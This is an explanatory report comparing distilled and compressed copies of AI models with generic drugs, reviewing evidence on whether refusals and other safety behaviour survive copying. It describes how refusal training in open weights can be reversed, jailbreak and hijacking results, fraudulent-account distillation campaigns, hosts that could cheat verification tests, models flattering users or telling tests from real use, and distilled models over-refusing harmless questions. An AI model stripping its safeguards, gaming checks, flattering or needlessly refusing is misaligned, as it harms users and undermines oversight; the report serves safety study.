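# Copied AI Models and Generic Drugs: Checking Whether Safety Behaviour Survives, and Whether Copying Speeds Up Racing

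## Copied models and generic drugs: the background

A copied AI model is one that a developer builds to reproduce the abilities of an existing model, usually at a lower cost to train or run. The most common method is distillation, in which the developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. Other developers compress a model they already hold, or rebuild a rival's abilities independently. Medicine has an older equivalent in the generic drug, which is a copy of a brand-name drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence that each generic matches its original before approving it for sale. AI has no such routine review, so anyone who uses, buys or regulates these systems has to ask whether a cheaper model that performs nearly as well as a leading one is also as safe.

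One model released in 2026 suggests that it is not. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and within weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had examined it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the Anthropic Claude models that performed comparably.

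GLM-5.2's safety results were mixed, which a buyer could not have learned from its ability scores alone. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a software exploit over many steps. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the test. However, it appeared more resistant than other Chinese models of its type to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working.

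GLM-5.2 may itself be a copy, but this is unproven. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled it from American models, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The case matters either way because it shows how little we can learn about a model's safeguards from its ability score.

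"Nearly as well" can still mean several months behind. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best freely downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For hacking skills, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. A few months can make a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest leading models.

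### Where abilities and safety behaviour come from

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever it predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to be helpful or avoid harm. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Computers can check sums and code, but developers rely mainly on people to rate the model's answers for helpfulness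 and harm.

Safety behaviour is anything a model does that limits harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, protecting private data, and staying within its instructions when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Developers can build some of it in early by removing hazardous material from the pre-training text, but they add most of it in post-training. By then the base model has learned a good deal of chemistry that could help either a student or a poisoner, and post-training changes what the model does with that knowledge.

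The two can be separated quite cleanly inside the model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) draws on earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing the activity along that direction suppresses or strengthens refusals, depending on which way you push, without any retraining.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher, without needing the teacher's weights. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its replies, and adjusts the student's weights to make those replies more probable. If *x* is a prompt and *y* the teacher's reply, training reduces the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the student's probability of giving that reply. (An older version matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word,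 which requires closer access to the teacher.) The average covers only the prompts the developer chose to send. If these are mathematics problems and programming tasks, the training data contains almost nothing about how the teacher handles a request for a nerve agent, so training does not directly teach the student to handle it the same way.

Copying can save a developer a lot of money. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with outputs from its R1 model, according to Bengio and colleagues. That sum excludes V3's pre-training, so it covers only the transfer of a skill to an existing model.

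Small-scale experiments support the worry about safety. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning without the unstated constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe, and hypothesises that distillation transfers explicit task knowledge more readily than implicit limits. A student can also lose safety behaviour it already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made models more useful and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Evaluations of students tend to miss such changes because they focus on whether the student can do the teacher's tasks.

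Quantization, a form of compression, raises a milder version of the same question. It stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. To check that compression had not seriously damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. It could not do the same for safety because Z.ai had published no safeguard results. It is therefore unknown how far the refusal rates CAISI measured on the compressed model hold for the full-precision one.

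### Safeguards inside the model and around it

People seldom use a bare model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Model-level safeguards, such as a learned tendency to refuse, are trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are separate tools that the provider runs around the model: classifiers that screen prompts and replies, monitors that look for patterns of misuse, and the power to ban an account.

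Distillation can pass on only what shows in the original model's answers. A developer who queries the original through its public interface may collect some refusals that a filter produced, and the copy may learn to imitate them. The filter itself stays on the provider's servers, so anyone who wants the copy to have one must build a new one.

System-level safeguards complicate any comparison between a copy and its original. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the recent Claude and GPT models with these safeguards switched on, as the public uses them, and ran GLM-5.2 with none added, as it would run if a user downloaded and hosted it. That is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between the two products, but it cannot show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the added safeguards. Checking whether distillation preserved the original's trained behaviour would require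 testing both models without them.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run them and change them. Developers can release an original model openly or keep a distilled one private, so openness does not show whether a model was copied. It does affect which safeguards can last. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but a user who has them can often reverse it easily by retraining the model on harmful examples or suppressing the refusal direction described above. CAISI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A developer also cannot recall a release that turns out badly, because copies remain on other people's machines.

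### The bargain behind a generic drug

A generic drug has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form, route of administration and uses as the brand-name original. Its maker does not have to prove again that the ingredient works, because the original's maker has already done so through animal studies and then trials in people. UConn School of Pharmacy's *LAW* (2025), a course text for pharmacists, describes the usual sequence of human trials: a first phase that often has fewer than 20 healthy volunteers, a second with hundreds of patients, and a third with about a thousand. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs one to two billion dollars.

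Repeating the animal studies and clinical trials for a copy would cost a great deal and teach doctors very little. The generic's maker therefore files what FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)* calls an "abbreviated" application. It still covers the drug's chemistry, manufacturing and labelling, and FDA can still inspect the factory. In place of those studies, the maker shows that the generic is bioequivalent to the reference, the approved drug against which FDA compares it. This means the generic reaches the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent.

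The case for a generic drug starts with a reference drug that is safe and effective at a known dose. The reference drug's effects depend on how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood, and how fast. The generic delivers the same ingredient in the same amount over the same time, and its factory can make every batch alike. The generic will therefore be as safe and effective as the reference.

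American law reached this position in stages. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic that its maker had never tested for toxicity killed 105 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug works. These rules benefited patients, but makers of copies now had to pay to repeat studies that the original's maker had already completed. UConn School of Pharmacy reports that by 1983 only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic competitor.

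The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let the FDA approve generics based on bioequivalence, without requiring companies to repeat safety and efficacy trials. It also gave generic companies a way to challenge patents before selling their drugs. Brand-name companies received longer patents to make up for time lost in FDA review, and guaranteed periods without generic competition.

Generics made up 19% of US prescription drug purchases in that year and more than 53% by 2004, according to FDA's *40th Anniversary of the Generic Drug Approval Pathway*. *Working Together to Increase Access to Generic Drugs* (Kozak, 2026), a presentation from FDA's generics office, gives the latest official figure, which is more than 90% of dispensed medications. The industry's count, in AAM's *2026 Savings Report* (2026), is 89% of prescriptions for 2025, so about nine in ten is a safe estimate.

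### Where the comparison breaks

Approval of a generic drug relies on a regulator's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. No regulator has made such a finding about a leading AI model. CAISI's assessments report how a model behaved in certain tests, without approving it or setting a pass mark. Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. They also warned that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, which a drug cannot do.

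A copy could match its original perfectly and still be dangerous. Human raters tend to reward agreeable answers, for instance, and models trained on their ratings sometimes flatter users. Attackers also still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate. A faithful copy would share both weaknesses. Equivalence can support the claim that a copy is no worse than the original, which is useful to a buyer who has already accepted the original's risks, but not FDA's stronger claim that a generic is safe. Congress required proof from the makers of original drugs in 1938 and 1962, and only in 1984 excused the makers of copies from repeating it. AI regulation has not followed that order, so a regulator that borrowed the 1984 shortcut today would have no earlier proof to rely on.

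The other problem is that safety in language models has no known equivalent of a drug's blood level. Concentration in the blood can stand in for a drug's effect because most swallowed medicines must pass through the blood to reach the place where they act. If two tablets deliver the same amount of the same ingredient into the blood at the same rate, their effects on the rest of the body will be the same. In a language model, the nearest candidate is perhaps the refusal direction, but it concerns only refusals. Measuring it would not show whether the model leaks private data or obeys an instruction hidden in an email.

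Separate measures of safety can move in opposite directions in the same copied model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. Under one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked data 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. But they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused about 0.5%. Averaging the two results would hide both changes, and how much each matters depends on what the buyer uses the model for. Leaks matter more in a hospital records office, for example, and refusals matter more in a philosophy course.

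Drug regulators face a similar problem. Blood levels are a poor guide to a medicine that acts locally, such as an asthma inhaler or an eczema cream, and it is difficult to measure how much of the drug reaches the lung or the skin over time. FDA's *Impact Story* on these complex drugs lists this difficulty as one reason many of them still have no generic. Checking a copied model is more like checking an inhaler than a tablet, because the easy measurements are a poor guide to whether its safety behaviour has survived.

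## Finding out how the copy was made

Whoever checks a copy should first find out how its developer made it, because the method determines which of the original's behaviours could have carried over. The main routes are listed below, from the closest copy to the most distant. One product can combine several routes. GLM-5.2, for example, may be distilled, and Z.ai appears to serve it at reduced precision.

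### Copies that start from the original's weights

The closest copy of a model is the original weights running on another company's computers. Once a developer releases the weights, any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers in one catalogue in late 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Every host gets the refusal training in the weights but not the original provider's filters, and hosts differ in what they add instead. They also differ in numerical precision and in how much text the model can take in at once. Li and colleagues, whose company runs a service that routes requests between hosts, conclude that a model's name does not identify the service a customer gets. They measured price, speed and reliability, so it is still unclear how much safety varies between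 hosts.

A host can change a model's behaviour by accident. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which proposes ways to check hosted models, gives the example of an honest host that runs the right weights but uses different numerical software or splits text into pieces differently. Other hosts may serve a lower-precision version without telling customers, a problem that *compar:IA* (2026) also raises about some suppliers to the French government's platform for comparing chatbots. A dishonest host could substitute another model and report it under the name the customer asked for.

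*Token Arena* (2026) tests for such changes by sending the same 1,024 prompts to the host and to the developer's own service, then comparing the probabilities each gives to the possible next words. A perfect match scores 100, and anything below 95 counts as quantized or modified. A host could cheat by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the real model. A high average could also hide a change that affects only the few prompts a model should refuse.

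Quantization also starts from the original's weights, but rounds them. In the 4-bit versions that people run on laptops and phones, each weight takes one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. Third parties can often make these versions with a single command, and they usually test only what the model can do.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit versions. Two changed in opposite directions, and the third showed no significant change. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals), down from 45.0%, and also refused more harmless requests worded in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer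 and let the model continue. It produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, according to an AI judge. Kaya's own labelling put the increase at about 19 percentage points, with wide uncertainty.

Kaya then tested whether any errors of that size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors made almost no difference on average, while reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. Another popular 4-bit format did not shift either model. Describing a copy as "4-bit" is therefore too vague, and the checker needs to know the exact file and the software that produced it.

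### Distillation from the teacher's probabilities

A distilled student has its own weights, so it learns the teacher's behaviour only through training. In the most informative kind of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives, at each point in a text, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This usually requires access to the teacher's weights, so the developer is typically shrinking its own model or an open-weight one.

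Training adjusts the student to reduce a single number, called the loss. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* uses a common form of it:

loss = (1 − α) × text loss + α × KL(*t* ‖ *p*)

The text loss is again the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the prompts *x*, but *y* is now the reference answer in the training data.

The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities, *p*, are from the teacher's, *t*. At each position in the text it is

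KL(*t* ‖ *p*) = Σ *t*(*w*) log [*t*(*w*) / *p*(*w*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *w*. Training then averages the result over all positions. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and large when the student gives very little probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. At 0 the student learns only from the reference answers, at 1 it learns only from the teacher, and the paper uses 0.5.

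Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of opening its reply to a borderline request with "Sorry" and a 40% chance of opening with "Sure". A student that gives those words 20% and 80% has a divergence of 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. Training would make the student more likely to refuse. A single written reply would contain only one of the two words, which is why *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full probabilities as a richer signal.

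Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use −Σ *t*(*w*) log *p*(*w*) for the teacher term instead of the KL divergence. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other. They also divide both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. Their best students came from a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

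A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities still learns only from the prompts its developer chose. The quality of the teacher also matters. In experiments on models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge and colleagues found that students diverged further from their teachers as the teachers improved. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student. So someone who learns which model was the teacher still has to measure how much of its behaviour the student acquired.

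### Distillation from written answers, and independent rebuilding

A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can collect its written answers instead, use them as *y* in the text loss, and set α to 0. In principle, the student can still learn the same probabilities. If the developer sent the borderline request a thousand times, about 600 replies would begin with "Sorry", and the student could learn the 60:40 split from them. But each reply costs money. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said the attraction is paying for one expensive answer and using it repeatedly. A student trained on one reply per prompt learns much less precisely how the teacher handles borderline cases.

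Developers may also train on only some of the answers they collect. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They turned these into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Filtering the teacher's replies for quality can unintentionally remove refusals, because a refusal scores badly as an answer. Suppose the teacher refuses a certain kind of request 90 times out of 100. If the developer discards those refusals and keeps the other ten replies, the student trains only on replies that comply. In symbols, the student learns *t*(*y* | *x*, *y* kept) instead of *t*(*y* | *x*). The loss formula is the same either way, so a developer could describe its training method accurately and still leave out the filter, which is the step that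 matters most for safety.

In independent rebuilding, a developer trains its own model using published papers on model design, training data and post-training. This copies methods but not the original's behaviour, so whether the new model refuses dangerous requests depends on the new developer's safety training. A buyer can still compare the two models, but a difference would reflect the two developers' choices, not damage from copying. In practice, the line between rebuilding a model and training on its output is blurred, because public web text now contains many chatbot answers and a developer can train on a rival's output without setting out to collect it.

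### How a drug company takes a product apart

A generic-drug company also starts with a finished product without having its recipe. The label names the active ingredient and its strength, and usually lists inactive ingredients such as fillers, binders and coatings, but not their amounts. The company's chemists buy samples from several batches of the original, separate them into their components and measure the amount of each. They also determine the active ingredient's crystal form and particle size, since both affect how quickly it dissolves.

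The chemists then infer the manufacturing process. A tablet's density and grain structure, for example, can suggest whether the original's maker pressed dry powder directly or first wetted it to form granules. The company makes trial batches and stirs them in warm fluid alongside the original, measuring how much of the drug each has released at set times. If the copy releases it too slowly, the company might grind the drug more finely or add more of the substance that makes the tablet break up. It repeats this until the two release curves match, then tests the copy in people.

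Some facts about how a tablet was made can't be recovered from the tablet. A solvent may have evaporated without leaving a measurable trace, and different sequences of steps can produce the same result. Chemists may miss an impurity they didn't think to look for, and they can learn little from a few samples about how much later batches will vary. The generic company can manage without this information about the original because it designs its own process, which it must describe to the FDA.

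Someone checking a copied model from outside can study its answers, and its weights if these are public, but cannot tell from them which prompts the developer used or which answers the developer discarded. Two students might refuse the same test prompts, one because it learned to refuse from the teacher and the other because it kept its refusals from earlier training. They could then behave differently on a prompt outside the test. Without the developer's records, an outsider has to use published papers, accusations by other companies and the model's behaviour to work out how the copy was made.

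### Allegations of large-scale distillation

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the alleged teachers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

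These are one company's counts of activity on its own service. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy institute, calls them provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from request metadata and other technical evidence. But Anthropic competes with these companies and argues that its findings strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, which it already supported. The counts also do not show how many exchanges became training data. The Shanghai team needed only 10,750 examples for its project, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered a lot, while MiniMax may have discarded many of its 13 million.

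For a safety check, the content of the exchanges matters more than their number. Anthropic lists reasoning, coding and the use of software tools as the main targets. If that is right, most of the answers concerned harmless tasks and would have taught a student model little about refusing. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to produce scores for training a student by reinforcement learning. That student could pick up some of Claude's judgement without imitating its wording.

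DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Such training could give a copy a behaviour the original lacks. Anthropic says models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it presents no tests of such models.

The US government made broader accusations in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique, but say that these companies have made it the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had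 distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June of that year.

A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and FBI carries more weight than a competitor's complaint, but either its dates or its list of models must be wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September.

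A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, Chan reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry describes distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. The ministry had made the same point about American companies in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That month, Chinese officials also told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Much of this defence concerns whether distillation is wrong, but a safety checker needs to know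 whether it happened and with what data.

The most useful public evidence comes from Chinese developers' own documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models. Together, these documents are better evidence that the practice is widespread than a rival's count of exchanges. But a paper about one research project cannot show how much American output went into a leading product such as Kimi K3.

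There is also disagreement about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and points out that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. The account from the people familiar with the developers' work is plausible, since even a distilled model needs a capable base and a lot of further training. It also complicates a safety check, because a partly distilled model's refusals could come from its teacher or from its developer's own work.

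### Inferring origin from behaviour

If a developer will not say which model it copied, the copy's habits may help identify the original. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compared how 18 models handled customer-service tasks with software tools. Every model has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, so that step doesn't help identify a model's origin. But some models also take the optional step of looking up the booking first to double-check it. The researchers treated a tool as required if every model that completed the task had used it, and measured how often two models made the same choice about the optional ones. They also compared the order of steps and the reuse of earlier results, and used another AI model to compare the style of the replies.

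The reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 stood out among the Chinese models. It agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tool choices, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did (81.0%). It also resembled Claude more closely than it resembled GPT-5, which fits Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot.

In a controlled experiment that supports the method, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude carrying out tasks. On a combined tool-use score, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a more general measure, which did not separate required steps from optional ones, similarity rose by 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for R1, so an investigator using that measure could easily have suspected the wrong teacher.

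The method is less certain for models already on the market. The experiment tested one student model whose teacher was known, and the researchers could not repeat it on public models with a confirmed teacher because those models were too poor at using tools. The differences between models are also small. The ordinary version of Kimi-K2 scored 77.9% on the combined measure of similarity to Claude, below OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 79.5%, so a score in that range is weak evidence of copying.

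Models may also resemble each other without direct copying, because their developers use much of the same web text and many of the same published methods, or because both models learned from the same third one. A similarity score doesn't show which model came first, so an investigator also needs release dates or training records. Even strong evidence of copying wouldn't show whether safety behaviour survived, because a developer could produce this kind of resemblance by distilling only customer-service tasks, without sending the teacher a dangerous request.

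## What safety behaviour a distilled model keeps, loses and picks up

When a developer's records are missing, controlled experiments are the best guide to what a copy has kept. Researchers choose the teacher, the student and the training data, then test the student before and after training. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models. Most also freeze the student's own weights and train a small add-on called an adapter, a method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA takes much less computing power than changing every weight, but the results may not carry over to the full training a large developer would do.

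### Losing refusals while learning harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* provides the clearest evidence of loss. The researchers distilled three student models from larger models in the same families: LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen. The students had two to three billion parameters and had already had safety training. The researchers trained them on about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, then sent them harmful requests from four benchmarks and used automated judges to count how often each student complied.

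After distillation, LLaMA's compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.18% to 39.75% on HarmBench, and Gemma's rose from 16.04% to 51.36% on SORRY-Bench. But no student complied with more than 6% of the requests in AdvBench, so a developer who tested only with AdvBench could have missed the problem.

These students trained on text in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Training on the same data formatted as plain text appeared to do less harm. With plain text, Gemma complied with only 19.18% of SORRY-Bench requests, and Qwen's HarmBench rate rose only from 17.69% to 17.81%, compared with 30.81% in chat format. LLaMA's HarmBench rate still rose to 29.81%. The paper suggests training students on plain text and adding the chat markers only when the trained models are in use.

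But training on plain text may only have hidden the damage. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the markers, and when the researchers tested without them, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 40.99% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.92% before distillation. Qwen's rate rose from 44.92% to 57.65%, slightly worse than the chat-trained version's 54.09%. Gemma also gained little in chat from plain-text training. Its score on ordinary tasks there rose from 22.35 to 23.63, compared with 30.18 for the chat-trained version. Both the loss of safety and the gain in ability seem to have occurred mostly in the format these students trained on.

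The paper blames the student's format for most of the damage and gives the teacher's format a minor role. Its own results don't fit that explanation. The researchers varied the two formats separately, with these rates of harmful compliance:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | LLaMA on HarmBench | Gemma on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.18% | 16.04% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.81% | 19.18% |
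| Plain | Chat | 11.44% | 16.90% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75% | 51.36% |

LLaMA's rate rises sharply only when the teacher and student use the same format, whichever format that is. Gemma's rate shows a large rise only when both use chat format. The student's format does not seem to be the main cause, because the fourth row would then look much more like the last one. Perhaps the student gets a less useful signal from a teacher that uses a different format, and so changes less overall, but the experiment did not test this. For now, a checker should ask which format each model used.

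The same study also examined the refusal direction, described earlier, in the students. In the LLaMA student trained on plain text, this direction hardly moved (its similarity to the original was 0.97, where 1 means identical), and it separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. Yet the student's HarmBench compliance had more than doubled. The refusal direction was the nearest candidate for an AI equivalent of blood level, but checking it would not have revealed that this student's refusals had weakened.

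The experiment was limited to one harmless dataset, adapters and automated judges. It also measured how much of the student's earlier safety training survived, not how much of the teacher's behaviour it picked up, so the result depends on treating the starting model as the baseline. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports that a distilled copy of a medical model gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for the original and 46% for the copy's starting model.

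### Better on some measures, worse on others

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* averaged the results of four models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary models of similar sizes. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for the ordinary ones. Their toxicity scores were close (20.28% against 17.72%). On a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from about 80% in the ordinary models to about 20% in the distilled ones. Yet the distilled models also refused more of the harmless moral questions described earlier, so they were not less cautious in every way.

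The distilled models leaked personal details less often than the ordinary ones. When the prompt included three examples of an assistant declining to reveal such details, the distilled models leaked them 5.12% of the time and the ordinary ones 22.36%. Without any examples, the rates were 81.47% and 86.30%. On this evidence, a hospital could reasonably prefer the distilled models and still decide that neither kind was fit to handle its records.

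The researchers also asked about events in late 2025, after all the models' training data ended. The right response was to decline to answer, which the distilled models did 8.15% of the time and the ordinary ones 24.52%.

The paper proposes using KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have drifted from the ordinary version's, as a warning sign, but its own figures suggest caution. On neutral prompts from the toxicity test, a small distilled model had drifted slightly further than one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346). Yet toxicity rose by less than three percentage points on average for the distilled models and by almost 14 for those trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the averages cover more models than the drift figures do. Still, a large change in outputs can be harmless, so a checker has to look at what changed.

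This study is also weaker evidence about distillation than the experiment on chat formats, because the researchers tested existing public models, and the distilled and ordinary ones may also differ in their other training. A distilled model that gives more stereotyped answers could have learned them from R1, lost restraint it once had, or started from a model that already gave such answers. To tell these apart, researchers would need scores for R1 and for the exact model each distilled model started from.

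### Teaching refusals by distillation

If students lose refusals because their training data contains none, training them on the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests might fix this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, trained three students on its replies, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts.

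All three students gave more unsafe answers after distillation, although their teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any of theirs. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase could be chance. The students also became worse at school mathematics.

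The damage probably came from the kind of reply o1-mini gave. An AI grader classed 57.2% of the replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play. A small student may learn from these more sophisticated replies to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary replies, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed, though the loss in mathematics remained. The test was preliminary, but it fits the earlier point about filtering, that which replies a developer keeps can matter as much as which prompts it sends.

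Distillation can teach a student model to refuse requests when the developer controls the teacher more closely. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's internal activity at one layer, which makes it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The student is the same model without this change.

A student that copied this teacher completely would be useless, so SafeSteer copies its preferences for only a few tokens. It first runs the teacher on 160 harmless prompts and collects the refusals. At each position, it compares the probability the teacher gives each token with the probability the normal model gives it, and the tokens with the largest ratios receive a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes form a set, *S*. The student then writes its own replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training reduces

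loss = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *t*(*w*)]

where *p* is again the student's probability, *t* is the teacher's, and the sum runs only over tokens *w* in *S*. This has the form of the KL divergence given earlier with student and teacher swapped. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary is meant to protect the student's other abilities.

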